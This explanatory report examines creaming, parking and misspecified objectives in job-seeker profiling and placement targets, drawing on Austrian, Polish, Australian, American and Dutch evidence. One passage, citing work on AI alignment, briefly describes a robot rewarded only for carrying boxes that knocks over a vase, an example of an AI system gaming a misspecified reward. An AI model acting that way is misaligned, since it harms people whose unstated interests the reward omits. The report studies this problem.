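# Creaming and misspecified objectives in job-seeker profiling systems

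## What profiling systems do and what creaming means

Job-seeker profiling sorts unemployed people into groups by a score to decide what help each person gets. A public employment service, the state agency that registers unemployed people and helps them find work, usually does the sorting. Governments often judge these agencies, and the private firms that some of them hire, by how many clients end up in a job. An agency judged this way, with a score that shows who is easy to place, may spend its money on people who would have found work without its help.

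Public employment services mainly counsel job seekers and place them in jobs. In Austria, the national service, the AMS, must raise people's chances of employment, lower unemployment and meet the demand for skilled workers, according to the labour ministry's objectives for 2026, BMASGPK's *Arbeitsmarktpolitische Zielvorgaben* (2026). Services also offer training, wage subsidies and similar help, which the policy literature calls active labour market programmes and this report calls support programmes. Many pay unemployment benefits too. WAPES's *Public Employment Services urged to boost response to labour market shocks* (2026), which summarises a survey by the world association of such services, reports that only 38% of the countries surveyed offer the full range, with both income support and labour market programmes. Australia has gone furthest in contracting out. Private contractors have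 delivered its employment services since 1998, while a government agency, Centrelink, assesses job seekers.

### Why services ration help, and how

There is not enough help for every jobseeker. Greek counsellors had an average of 665 clients each in May 2024, even after a round of hiring, according to the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*. A counsellor would need more than eight working weeks to give each client a single half-hour. Greece's shortage is severe, but other countries have shortages too. *Trends in PES* (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the 32 public employment services in the European network in spring 2025. Twenty-four named limited resources as a current challenge, and 20 had fewer staff than two years before.

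An employment service that takes people in the order they arrive either pays to help people who did not need it or is late in reaching those who did, as Loxha and Morgandi (2014) point out in *Profiling the Unemployed*, a World Bank review. Most agencies therefore choose whom to help, and *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019) distinguishes three ways of choosing.

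The first is a fixed rule, such as an age limit or a set number of months out of work. Until October 2018, the Flemish service in Belgium aimed to reach job seekers under 25 within four months and everyone else within twelve. Yet a young person in Flanders is more likely to find work than a 55-year-old with the same schooling. The rule reflected political priorities, including the European Union's promise of early help to the young, more than the risk of staying unemployed.

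Caseworkers can also profile job seekers using their own judgment. Desiere and colleagues describe how caseworkers in Germany sorted people into "easy" and "hard-to-integrate" after an hour's interview at the start of unemployment. This method uses information that no database holds, but the quality of the decision depends on the caseworker's time and skill.

Statistical scoring uses the records of past job seekers to estimate how traits such as age, education and work history were associated with finding a job, then applies those estimates to each new client. The Flemish service's model now uses more than 400 characteristics, while the Dutch service narrowed 550 candidate items down to 20.

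In practice, employment services combine these methods. The Dutch service uses a score to decide who sees a counsellor early and a fixed rule to interview everyone still unemployed after six months. Poland's tool combined them differently. Officials wrote rules that assigned points, and the points added up to a score. Desiere and colleagues call all three methods profiling, which affects how to read statistics on how common profiling is.

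### Creaming, parking and wasted help

Suppose a bookkeeper has an 80% chance of being in work a year from now without any programme, a shop assistant has a 40% chance, and a 58-year-old labourer with a bad back has a 10% chance. These are their baseline chances. A training course would raise the bookkeeper's chance to 82%, the shop assistant's to 55% and the labourer's to 14%. Their gains are therefore two, fifteen and four percentage points. A gain is the causal effect of the course on a person's chance of being in work.

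If the service trains a hundred bookkeepers, 82 of them will be in work a year later, but 80 of those 82 would have been in work without the training. The placement rate is the share of people served who are in work at a set date, whether or not the service helped them, so here it is a high 82%. Economists use "deadweight" for money spent on outcomes that would have happened anyway.

Creaming means giving help first to people who would probably find work anyway, the bookkeepers in this example. Loxha and Morgandi warn that private providers may "cherry-pick" the clients who are easier to place. Parking means giving little or no help to people judged hard to place. The labourer stays registered, perhaps attends a short meeting now and then, and gets no expensive help. Creaming and parking often occur together because money spent on one group can't be spent on another, but they don't have to.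 A service that concentrates on shop assistants parks the labourers without creaming the bookkeepers.

Both words describe a pattern of who gets help, whether or not anyone intended it. The pattern doesn't require an algorithm, since a caseworker with a monthly quota can cream from memory. Creaming isn't necessarily wasteful either. If people with high baseline chances of finding work also gained the most from help, serving them first would be both creaming and good value. Someone who starts at 80% cannot gain more than 20 percentage points, but within that limit, only evidence on gains can show whether serving such people first is good value.

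### Three meanings of need

Critics of creaming usually say that help should go to those who need it most. But "need" has at least three meanings, and who should get help can depend on which one is used.

Need can mean a low baseline chance, in which case the labourer comes first. Most profiling tools use this meaning. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), which uses German administrative records, treats profiling as the task of finding the people at greatest risk of long-term unemployment. Need can also mean how much a programme would help someone, in which case the shop assistant comes first because she would gain the most. A third meaning is hardship, or how badly off a person is, whatever the forecast. The bookkeeper may then have the strongest claim of the three if she has just fled a violent partner and is sleeping on a friend's sofa. Greek law comes close to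 this third meaning. Its list of vulnerable groups includes homeless people, victims of domestic violence, refugees, single parents and former prisoners. The law treats these groups as disadvantaged in getting work, but it lists them by circumstance rather than by any estimate of their chances.

The policy literature tends to shift from one meaning to another. Desiere and colleagues write of directing resources to the job seekers "most in need of help" and, in the same passage, of avoiding the cost of helping people who would have found a job anyway. A score for someone's baseline chance of finding work only partly serves the second aim. It can show who will probably find work without help, but not whether a given course would help the rest. Loxha and Morgandi note that sorting clients into segments does not reveal which programmes work best for each segment, which requires separate evaluation.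 In the OECD's spring 2023 survey, 78% of services had a profiling tool, but only 34% had a tool designed to steer people towards particular support programmes.

Researchers have tried to base allocation on the other meanings. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites work that uses differences in programme effects to find the best match of programmes to people. It also cites a proposal by Körtner and Bach to give extra weight to reducing inequality between job seekers. Nobody can choose between these aims from data alone, so IZA World of Labor, a research digest for policymakers, is right that building and using such tools requires normative decisions.

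### Where an objective can sit

Those decisions enter a profiling system in three different places, and a fault in one of them often gets blamed on another.

The prediction target is the outcome a model is built to predict. Australia, Italy and the Netherlands, for example, use the probability of being unemployed for more than twelve months. The OECD notes that some people who leave unemployment have given up looking for work, so a model that predicts exit from unemployment can count a discouraged job seeker as a success. Ireland and Austria chose to predict entry into employment instead, which requires better records.

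The allocation rule sets how much help each person gets, based on their score or category. The Flemish service predicts each person's chance of finding work within six months. It gives first priority to people below 35% and to those whose data are too incomplete for a score. The other groups get support as capacity allows.

The performance target is the measure used to judge or pay the agency, an office or a contractor. From 2000 the Australian government regularly published star ratings for more than 1,400 provider sites. Duell and de Moraes explain in *Review of statistical profiling* that the ratings counted paid placements and outcomes, adjusted statistically for the kind of clients and the state of the local labour market. Of the European services that Jalvingh and colleagues surveyed, eight named moving people from the register into employment among their main objectives for 2025, and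 eleven named reducing or avoiding long-term unemployment. The second objective leads staff to focus on rather different clients.

Objective misspecification is the general term for optimising a measurable proxy that differs from what the system is meant to achieve. It can happen at any of the three places. A model can predict its target accurately while the rule that uses its predictions sends help to the wrong people, and a sensible rule can fail because the office manager's bonus depends on something other than the rule's goal.

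Flanders and Austria show why the middle step, the allocation rule, matters so much. Both built models to predict a person's chance of finding work. Flanders gave priority to the people with the lowest chances, while Austria planned to give the most support to those with middling chances. A more accurate model would not have answered the objection that Austria's plan gave too little support to the lowest group, because that objection is to the allocation rule.

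### Austria, Poland and Australia

Most of the argument about creaming by score concerns three national systems. The best known is Austria's Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), known as the "AMS algorithm", which never went into nationwide use. The AMS began developing it in 2016 and meant to make it compulsory for advisers from 1 January 2021, according to Austria's high administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023). A pilot ran in 2019, according to the OECD's *Harnessing the potential of digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence*. The data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020.

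| System | Years in use | What it scored | Group given most help | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria: AMAS | Pilot only | Chance of unsubsidised work, in the short and the long term | Middle (planned) | Abandoned |
| Poland: profiling questionnaire | 2014–2019 | Distance from the labour market and readiness to work, in points | Middle | Abolished |
| Australia: Job Seeker Classification Instrument (JSCI) | Since 1998 | Risk of twelve months or more out of work | Highest risk | In use at the time of Duell and de Moraes's review (2021/22) |

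Austria's AMS no longer had its AMAS profiling tool when a federal court found it lawful on 1 September 2025. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete the data and everything it had developed, and that its head, Johannes Kopf, ruled out a revival. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) nevertheless describes the judgment as supporting the tool's "continued use".

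The fourth column is the most relevant to creaming. Austria and Poland both gave priority to the middle group rather than the easiest, so "creaming" in the strict sense describes their approach poorly, and "parking" the lowest group describes it somewhat better. The usual argument for putting the middle first is that the top group will manage without help and that helping the bottom group would be expensive and achieve little. That argument depends on how much each group gains from help, which neither tool measured. In Australia, a higher risk score gives access to more help, so any creaming there would have to come from the providers who deliver it.

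### Who profiles job seekers in 2025 and 2026

Almost all employment services in Europe now sort job seekers in some way. All 32 services told Jalvingh and colleagues how they do their profiling and segmentation. Estonia does it entirely digitally, and Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden mostly so. Eighteen services mix digital and face-to-face steps. Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Italy, Liechtenstein and Slovenia work mostly in person, and Czechia, Finland, Hungary and Romania entirely so. These answers describe the channel more than the method. Poland is among the eighteen even though it had scrapped its points system years earlier, and Croatia's mostly in-person process includes a statistical aid for the counsellor.

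According to the OECD, statistical scoring has spread to Flanders, Wallonia, Estonia, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal. Germany still relies on its caseworkers, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*. Greece has used a questionnaire with fixed rules since 2018 and is revising it to rely more on data. Finland expects to introduce an AI tool in 2027 to assess job seekers' support needs. Outside the European network, Turkey's employment service sorts job seekers into three risk levels by how likely they are to be unemployed for more than six months, as described in Euroguidance's *AI supported profile counselling in Turkish employment service*.

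It is less clear how much of this involves AI. The European Commission's *Trends in PES* (2026), a news summary of the capacity survey, reports that 63% of public employment services use AI "for profiling or matching". The survey itself gives 19 out of 32, about 60%, and counts AI in any service they provide, including career chatbots and document recognition. The OECD's figure for profiling alone, from spring 2023, is roughly one in six.

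## Why a placement target can favour easy cases

A placement target counts someone who would have found work anyway as much as someone who would not. An employment service can therefore improve its results by changing whom it helps, without helping anyone more. To see when this does harm, let p0 be a job seeker's chance of finding work without the programme and p1 the chance with it, so that the gain is p1 − p0.

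### One training place and four objectives

A service with fewer places than job seekers has to decide what it wants from those places. It could pursue any of these objectives:

- Participants placed: the largest possible sum of p1 over the people it serves. Dividing that sum by the number served gives the expected placement rate.
- Jobs caused: the largest possible sum of p1 − p0.
- Lowest chance first: the people with the lowest p0, whatever their p1.
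- Weighted gains: the largest possible sum of w × (p1 − p0), where the weight w is higher for people with a lower p0.

Suppose three people want the only place on a course. The course would raise the chance of finding work from 70% to 75% for an easy case, from 40% to 55% for a middle case, and from 10% to 20% for a hard case. The last row of the table uses 1 − p0, the chance of staying out of work, as the weight.

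| Objective | Easy case | Middle case | Hard case | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants placed (p1) | 75 | 55 | 20 | Easy |
| Jobs caused (p1 − p0) | 5 | 15 | 10 | Middle |
| Lowest chance first (p0) | 70 | 40 | 10 | Hard |
| Weighted gains | 1.5 | 9 | 9 | Middle or hard |

The tie between the middle and hard cases in the last row is a coincidence of the numbers. The middle case gains one and a half times as much as the hard case, so the hard case gets the place only if its weight is more than one and a half times the middle case's. How much extra weight the worst off deserve is a political choice. The easy case cannot get the place under any weights that favour the worst off, because it has both the smallest gain and the smallest weight.

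The placement rate is a flawed target because it leaves out the people who did not get the training place. Without the course, the expected number in work among the three is 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1, or 1.2. Training the easy case raises that to 1.25, training the hard case to 1.3 and training the middle case to 1.35. An office judged by how many of all its registered job seekers were in work, trained or not, would therefore choose the middle case, as it would if judged by the number of jobs its training caused. But this total also depends on the local economy, and one factory closure could hide everything the office's training had achieved.

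Now suppose the course raises the hard case's chance to 30%, a gain of 20 points. A service that wants to cause as many jobs as possible now gives the place to the hard case instead of the middle one. An office judged by placements still trains the easy case, because 75% is still more than 30%. A profiling score that predicts p0 would be the same in both versions, because the baseline chances have not changed.

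The priority switches to the hard case when that person's chance of finding work with help passes 25%. Austria planned to put the middle group first, and Poland did so. If the purpose of such a rule is to get people into jobs they would not otherwise have found, it depends on an estimate of how much each group gains from help.

### When creaming costs jobs

The harm from a placement target depends on how jobseekers' gains from a programme relate to their chances of finding work without it. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *A Formal Model of a Performance Incentive System*, modelled the possibilities for an American training centre with a fixed budget. In the simplest version, the centre values its trainees' total gains, net of costs, and a reward that rises with their earnings just after the programme.

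If training raises everyone's chance of finding a job by the same amount, say ten percentage points, the choice of trainees doesn't affect how many extra people find work. A centre rewarded for placements then takes only the people most likely to find work without training. This doesn't make the programme less efficient, and the harm falls entirely on the people it turns away. The paper treats equal gains as a special case with little relevance to real programmes.

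If gains are unrelated to baseline chances, the centre gives up some gain to report a higher placement rate, so it causes fewer jobs and also serves fewer of the worst off. If gains rise exactly in step with baseline chances, the target changes nothing, because the centre would choose the same people if it selected by gain. The losses are greatest when gains tend to fall as baseline chances rise, as in the revised example above, where the gains are 5, 15 and 20 points and an office following the placement target trains the person who benefits least.

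Heckman and his co-authors define creaming by p1, because the reward depends on outcomes with help. Creaming more usually means favouring people who would find work anyway, which depends on p0. Someone whose chance would rise from 20% to 80% fits the first definition but not the second. An office with a placement target would have a strong incentive to train them, and doing so would also be an excellent use of a training place. But such people may be rare. Earlier research cited in the paper found that most of the variation in American trainees' outcomes reflected how they would have done without training. Caseworkers could forecast outcomes reasonably well but were poor at forecasting gains. An adviser who selects for a high p1 will therefore mostly choose people with a high p0.

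Most targets also measure employment soon after the programme ends, so a centre would prefer a client who gains early over one who gains just as much over their working life but later. A client who would have found a well-paid job anyway counts as a success, even if the centre's help only brought the job forward by a week or two. Someone who wants to finish school and then take a two-year vocational course would probably still be studying when employment is measured, and so would count as a failure even if the course would benefit them for decades.

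Some schemes pay a bonus once the placement rate reaches a set level, such as 60%, and this makes the pressure to cream strongest in offices near that level. Using the original numbers from the table, an office that expects 59 placements from 100 trainees can raise its expected rate above 60% by replacing two hard cases with two easy ones. That adds 1.1 expected placements but lowers total gains by a tenth of a job. An office expecting 40 placements would have to replace more than a third of its trainees in this way to get the bonus, and one expecting 75 has no need to change anything.

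Heckman and colleagues give three reasons why governments don't simply pay for gains. Evaluations that estimate gains usually take years, which is too slow to guide a manager. Their methods cause disputes, especially when they involve deciding at random who gets help. Evaluations also need expensive specialists, whereas counting who has a job becomes routine once the records exist.

### Subtracting the placements that were coming anyway

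A simpler correction, which requires no experiment on each client, credits an office only for placements above the number expected for its clients. *Setting the Standards* (Courty, Heinrich and Marschke, 2011) expresses this as measured performance minus a benchmark. If the benchmark for each person is p0, the easy case in the original example earns the office an expected 75 − 70 = 5 points, the middle case 15 and the hard case 10. The office's interest then matches the aim of getting people jobs they would not otherwise have found.

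The United States tried a version of this under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), its largest federal training programme until 2000. The Labor Department started from the result of the training centre at the 25th percentile nationally. It then adjusted the standard for each centre using a regression, which estimated statistically how results varied with clients' characteristics and local conditions. The adjustment lowered the standard for centres in depressed areas and raised it for those that enrolled fewer welfare recipients or disabled people than average.

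The American formula adjusted for differences in the results of people who had been through training, so its benchmark was closer to p1 than to p0. If the benchmarks are 75%, 55% and 20%, an office of average skill earns nothing extra from any of the three cases, so it no longer has a reason to favour the easy one. That is an improvement, but the office has no reason to favour the middle case either. To reward gains, the government needs to know how similar people fare *without* the programme.

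Old records may not show a person's chance of finding work without the course. If people like the middle case were usually given the course, the records will show about 55% of them in work, and a model trained on those records will wrongly predict 55% as their baseline chance. Subtracting that from the 55% expected with the course gives an estimated benefit of zero, even though the course helped these people most.

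Even a benchmark that is right on average can fail when staff know things about clients that the formula omits. Suppose two men are both 55, unqualified and two years out of work. The formula gives each a 30% baseline chance of finding work. After an hour's conversation, their adviser knows that one has a driving licence and a cousin with a building firm. His real chance is 50%, and the course would raise it to 55%. The other has stopped opening his post. His real chance is 10%, and the course would raise it to 25%.

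Training the man with the cousin earns the office 55 − 30 = 25 points. Training the other man loses it 5 points, although the course would help him three times as much. The formula gives the right total for the two men together but the wrong score for each, so the adviser can raise the office's score by training only the man with the cousin.

Courty and colleagues conclude that adjusting the standards removes only some of the distortion. Lower standards for a disadvantaged group draw staff attention to that group, but staff will still pick the easiest people within it. The government can't solve this by asking advisers which clients are hard to place, because advisers would have an incentive to say that all of them are. Offering offices a special programme for hard cases, with a lower standard, has a similar weakness, because the offices that volunteer will tend to be those that know they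 can meet the standard easily.

A profiling score need not make creaming worse. If the government builds the benchmark from the same score that advisers see, the score gives them no advantage in selecting easy cases, because the benchmark already accounts for it. Advisers can gain an advantage when they know something the score leaves out, or when the benchmark uses less information than the score does.

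Benchmarks also go out of date. When the Workforce Investment Act replaced JTPA in 2000, nearly all states dropped the formula and negotiated their targets instead. Over the first three years, the average state unemployment rate rose from 3.94% to 5.35%, while the average target rose from 66.44% to 70.94%. When an office's target rises while jobs are disappearing, choosing easier clients is one of the few ways it can still meet the target.

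### Rewarding, predicting and specifying the wrong thing

Management research has long studied organisations that reward something other than what they want. Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* gave the problem its best-known name. One of his examples was the university, which hopes for good teaching but rewards published research. An employment service judged by placements fits the pattern if it hopes to get people into jobs they would not otherwise have found, or to reach the worst off.

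Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) later worked out, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, when it is better to offer no performance reward. They consider a worker with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils in basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

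The formal argument concerns a building contractor whose unmeasured work, such as attention to detail, is essential to the job. The customer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate α on measured work, such as finishing on time. The contractor will put in some effort without a bonus and finds effort on either task equally tiring.

When α is zero, the contractor doesn't mind how the effort is divided and will follow the customer's wishes. Any positive α makes measured work more profitable, so all the effort goes there and the essential work doesn't get done. A negative α penalises measured work, which shifts effort away from it and reduces total effort. It is therefore best to pay no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

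For an employment service, the measured task is placing people in jobs, and the unmeasured one might be patient work with someone who won't be ready for a job this year. The argument for a fixed budget assumes that staff will do decent work without a bonus and that the two tasks compete for the same time. The second assumption is plausible when there is only one training place or one free appointment. But some activities help with both tasks. If getting to know local employers helps an adviser place easy and hard cases alike, a reward for placements could improve the unmeasured work too. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations, the best bonus is larger when doing more of one task makes the other easier.

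A service can also get its prediction target wrong, which is a different fault from a bad reward. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that algorithms trained on a badly measured stand-in can reproduce racial bias on a larger scale, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others.

Their evidence comes from health care, and Mullainathan (2021) gives figures for one case in a lecture. A programme enrolled patients using a score that predicted how much care they would use. Use of care was a poor guide to illness because its relation to illness differed between Black and white patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 28% more chronic illness than white patients. They made up 18% of the patients enrolled automatically and would have made up 47% without the bias. The score predicted use of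 care accurately for both groups, so a standard accuracy check would not have revealed the bias.

An employment service makes the same sort of mistake if it wants to increase employment but ranks people by their baseline chance of finding a job (p0). Its model may still pass every accuracy test, because these tests compare predicted with actual employment and don't measure gains. Changing the performance target would not fix this, since an office paid for gains would still send people to the wrong courses if it had only p0 scores to guide it. Equally, an office with excellent estimates of gains has little reason to use them while its budget depends on placements.

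*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) connects the economics of contracts with the design of AI systems. Contracts have gaps because the parties fail to foresee some events, find others too costly to write down, and can't verify the rest. The paper argues that an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its actions, has gaps for much the same reasons, and it calls such misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

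The paper also points out that law and custom fill gaps in a person's contract but not in a machine's objective, a difference that matters for creaming. A robot that earns points only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A person paid by the box will walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention it, because she knows that other people would blame her, or charge her, for breaking it.

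An adviser with a placement target may still feel obliged to help a man who has stopped opening his post, even though the target doesn't reward it, because of her training, her colleagues' opinion or the law. An automatic allocation rule includes no such obligation unless someone writes it in. This is a reason to worry more about a bad objective in an allocation rule than about the same objective in a manager's annual targets, at least where staff are free to depart from the target. Advisers' sense of obligation offers less protection where a firm's survival depends on placement fees.

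### If staff prefer hard cases

A placement target can increase or reduce the number of jobs that training produces, depending on how strong the target is and whom staff would train without it. Staff preferences are an empirical question, and Heckman and colleagues allow for caseworkers with a "social worker mentality", who would rather serve the people with the lowest baseline chances. Without a target, such staff would train the hard case among the original three applicants, for a gain of 10 points. A modest reward for placements might move them to the middle case, where the gain is 15 points, but a stronger reward would move them to the easy case, where it is 5.

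This gives some support to Boettger and Greer's (1994) reply to Kerr, *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do it. JTPA could work in this way because centres that met their standards received extra money, and the people they served with it did not count towards the next year's results. A centre could cream with its main budget and spend the bonus on people who were hard to place.

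The size of these effects cannot be derived from theory, because it depends on how gains vary with baseline chances, whether early results predict later ones, and what staff would do without the target. The measured effect could be small even where the incentive is clear. *The Performance of Performance Standards*, by Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, found that JTPA centres responded to the standards but that creaming had little effect on efficiency in either direction.

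## Studies of programmes judged or paid by placements

The United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have run programmes that rewarded placements and in which people, rather than a profiling algorithm, decided who got help. Their records show how staff and contractors respond to a placement target alone. But a programme can end up with mostly people who are easy to place even if staff don't select them, so researchers first have to separate the staff's decisions from the applicants' own.

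### Telling creaming from self-selection

A person gets onto a training course in steps: becoming eligible, hearing about the programme, applying, being accepted and enrolling. Staff have most influence over the last two. A study that compares trainees with everyone eligible does not distinguish school dropouts who never heard of the programme from those whom a caseworker turned away.

Comparing trainees with applicants gets closer to what staff decided, but Heckman and colleagues point out that some applicants withdraw because they have found a job. They add that staff can shape the pool of applicants earlier, through their marketing or their choice of local charities as contractors.

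Neither comparison isolates the effect of the target, because caseworkers who accept the strongest applicants may have done so before anyone counted placements. To measure that effect, researchers need cases where the target changes, or is stronger for some groups than for others, while the applicants stay much the same.

### The American standards

The American training programme JTPA, which began in 1982, had funding for fewer than 3% of eligible people each year, so its roughly 600 local centres had plenty of room to choose whom to enrol. The law required centres to serve "those who can benefit from, and are most in need of" training, but these are not always the same people.

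States judged each centre mainly by the share of its participants in work and the average wage of those working. At first they measured both when people left the programme, and later 13 weeks after they left. Heckman and colleagues explain that 6% of the federal money went into awards for centres that did well. A successful centre could add as much as 20 to 30% to its regular budget. It couldn't pay the award to staff as bonuses, so a caseworker who creamed helped her centre without earning anything extra herself.

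Critics soon accused the centres of creaming. The Labor Department replied with a study which found that JTPA served substantially the same groups as the programme before it, Tugend (1985) reported in *New Job-Training Report Says ‘Creaming’ Charges Not Valid*. The comparison is relevant because the earlier programme had no performance standards in force. But JTPA had also cut trainees' allowances and abolished public service jobs, which would have changed who applied.

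### Who got a place

Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993), in *The Effect of Creaming on Placement Rates*, estimated the extent of creaming in Tennessee by comparing adults who entered JTPA in 1987 with a survey sample of eligible poor adults in the state. An earlier version, *Reality or Illusion* (1992), gives the details.

| Characteristic | Share of trainees | Share of eligible adults | Effect on chance of placement (percentage points) |
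|---|---|---|---|
| Receives disability benefit (SSI) | 4% | 12% | −19 |
| Lives in a large city | 24% | 62% | −17 |
| Receives family welfare (AFDC) | 13% | 12% | −14 |
| Did not finish high school | 36% | 73% | −13 |
| Female | 57% | 58% | −6 |
| Receives unemployment insurance | 7% | 2% | +7 |

The last column holds the other characteristics constant. High school dropouts and disabled people fit the creaming explanation, since they were hard to place and rarely enrolled, but women and welfare recipients do not. With other characteristics held constant, welfare recipients were more likely than others to enrol, although they were much harder to place.

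The researchers then estimated two linked equations, one for an eligible person's chance of enrolling and one for a trainee's chance of having a job within three months of finishing the course. From these they calculated that the placement rate would have fallen from 71% to about 62% if centres had drawn names at random from the eligible population. The earlier version put the fall at nearly 13 points and attributed more than a third of it to the shortage of training places in cities. That shortage reflects how the state distributed places between areas, not whom caseworkers chose within them.

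The nine points also reflect people's own decisions not to apply, which could raise or lower the figure. Many eligible people had steady, low-paid jobs and little interest in training, and their absence makes trainees look less employable than the eligible population. If the least educated had often not heard of JTPA, their absence would make trainees look more employable.

James Heckman and Jeffrey Smith tried to separate the steps using data from four training centres, in work that Heckman and colleagues summarise. Among people with less than ten years of schooling, not knowing about JTPA was a major reason for not taking part. But among applicants whom the centres had accepted, Black people, high school dropouts, people from poorer families and people without recent work were less likely to enrol. Staff had most influence at this final step, so it is reasonable to suspect creaming, but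 the gaps don't prove it because accepted applicants often drop out by themselves. In the national experiment on JTPA, 41% of the men and 37% of the women offered the programme did not take part.

### Caseworkers who preferred hard cases

The best evidence on caseworkers' own choices comes from Corpus Christi, Texas, where researchers had data on everyone who applied over two years. In *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996) used each applicant's characteristics to predict their earnings in the 18 months after entering the programme and their lifetime gain in earnings from taking part. They then checked which applicants the caseworkers had accepted.

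Caseworkers favoured applicants with low predicted earnings, the opposite of creaming. They showed only a weak preference for people with large expected gains. The comparison is among applicants, so differences in who had heard of the programme or wanted to join can't explain the result.

These data come from one centre out of more than 600. The paper suggests that the standards may have held back caseworkers who would otherwise have favoured the hardest cases even more. If so, a placement target can shift choices towards easier clients without visible creaming. The data can't confirm this, because the standards applied throughout the two years.

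By contrast, Carolyn Heinrich reports in her chapter of the book edited by Heckman and colleagues that front-line staff in Illinois did cream, both in enrolling people and in deciding which service each person got. The centre she studied in Cook County passed the targets on to the organisations that delivered its training. When it awarded contracts, it gave the most weight to a provider's past cost per placement, and it demanded better results from providers than the state demanded from the centre. Staff knew the targets well. Two centres are too few to show what made the difference, but a provider that may lose its contract has a stronger reason to cream than a caseworker who can't receive a bonus.

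There is also evidence that staff changed whom they enrolled because of the standards. JTPA's formula lowered a centre's target if the centre enrolled certain disadvantaged clients. According to Koning and Heinrich (2013), in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, later work by Courty, Marschke and Kim showed that providers considered a client's effect on their target as well as on their results. Applicants had no reason to know or care about the formula, so self-selection is unlikely to explain this.

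After 2000, when JTPA's successor dropped the formula in most states, the government's audit office interviewed officials in all 50 states. It concluded that the need to meet targets "may be the driving factor" in deciding who got help. Some areas limited the registration of laid-off workers whose old wages were high enough to be hard to match, because one target measured how much of their former pay they had recovered. Interviews like these show that managers felt pressure to meet targets, but not how many people they turned away.

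### Whether placements tracked gains

Rewarding placements would do little harm if the people who scored well on the targets were also those who gained most from the programme. Heckman and colleagues tested this using the national JTPA experiment. At 16 centres, researchers randomly divided accepted applicants into a group that could use JTPA and a control group that could not use it for 18 months.

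The difference between the two groups gives the average gain but not each person's gain, because nobody can be observed both with and without training. The researchers therefore sorted adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, schooling, welfare receipt and training centre, and estimated the average gain in each. They then checked whether the subgroups with the best short-term results also had the largest gains in earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months.

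They made 16 such comparisons for women and 16 for men. The relationship was negative in 15 of the comparisons for women and five of those for men. Only one of the 32 was statistically significant at the 5% level. In that one, subgroups of women with higher wages on leaving the programme had smaller gains in employment over 18 months. The government could therefore learn almost nothing about gains from the results it was rewarding. The evidence that it was rewarding the wrong people is weaker. For men, having a job 13 weeks after leaving was associated with larger earnings gains over 30 months, though this fell just short of significance.

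Five other studies, including another of JTPA, gave mixed to strongly negative results. The most favourable result came from a programme that trained fairly similar people for a single occupation.

Even staff who want to select the people who will gain most may be unable to identify them. Bell and Orr (2002), in *Screening (and creaming?) applicants to job training programs*, asked whether staff select the applicants who will benefit most or those who will have the best results whether or not they take part. They studied projects that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. Caseworkers there were poor at predicting who would gain, according to Heckman and colleagues, and removing the placement target would not have made them better at it.

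The finding that creaming under JTPA had little effect on efficiency comes from the same national experiment. Among women, those on welfare gained about $3,600 in earnings over 30 months, while the others appeared to lose about $900, which suggests that creaming was wasteful. Among men, those employed when they entered the experiment gained about $2,800 over 18 months, while those outside the labour force appeared to lose about $2,200, which suggests the reverse. In most other comparisons, there was no significant difference between easy and hard cases. But the samples were small, and Heckman and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed substantial losses among women.

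A second method ranked women by their earnings after the experiment began and assumed that training would not change their order. The bottom fifth earned nothing with or without training, so they gained nothing. Gains were fairly even between the 20th and 90th percentiles. On these figures, a centre lost no earnings gains by avoiding the bottom fifth, and one that took only the top half did little better than one that also took lower-ranked women. Caseworkers can't know these ranks in advance, however, because they depend on later earnings.

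### Dutch contracts that paid only for placements

The Netherlands offers a better test of payment because its contracts changed over time. From 2002 to 2005, the Dutch benefits agency assigned about 244,000 unemployed and disabled people to private firms, in groups averaging 29 people. At first it typically paid half the fee regardless of the result and half when a client found work. It then began to give some firms contracts that paid only for placements, and by 2005 these covered more than half of clients.

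Koning and Heinrich compared the change in outcomes for client categories that moved to full payment by results with the change for categories that did not. This removes fixed differences between the categories, but it assumes that their outcomes would have followed similar trends without the change in payment. The agency set the payment terms before firms bid, and firms didn't know which individuals they would get.

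The records also separate the roughly 2% of clients whom firms sent back as unsuitable from the 14% who simply never started. Firms sent few clients back because they could lose future contracts if they sent back too many. The table shows how full payment by results changed these and other outcomes.

| Outcome | Unemployed clients (percentage points) | Disabled clients (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
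| Sent back by the firm | −0.1 | +1.4* |
| Never started, but not sent back | −0.1 | +5.5* |
| Placed in a job | +2.8* | +1.2 |
| Placed on a contract of 6 to 12 months | +2.3* | +3.3* |
| Placed on a contract of over 12 months | +0.5 | −2.1 |

An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level. For unemployed people, the new contracts led to more placements, and there was no sign of creaming at entry. For disabled people, firms sent back more clients, many more clients never started, and there was no clear rise in placements overall.

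The first row is good evidence of creaming because the firm made the decision. The second is ambiguous because some of these people had found work before the programme began, and others never got an approved plan. A firm could also discourage a client from coming, and in the record this would look like the client's own choice.

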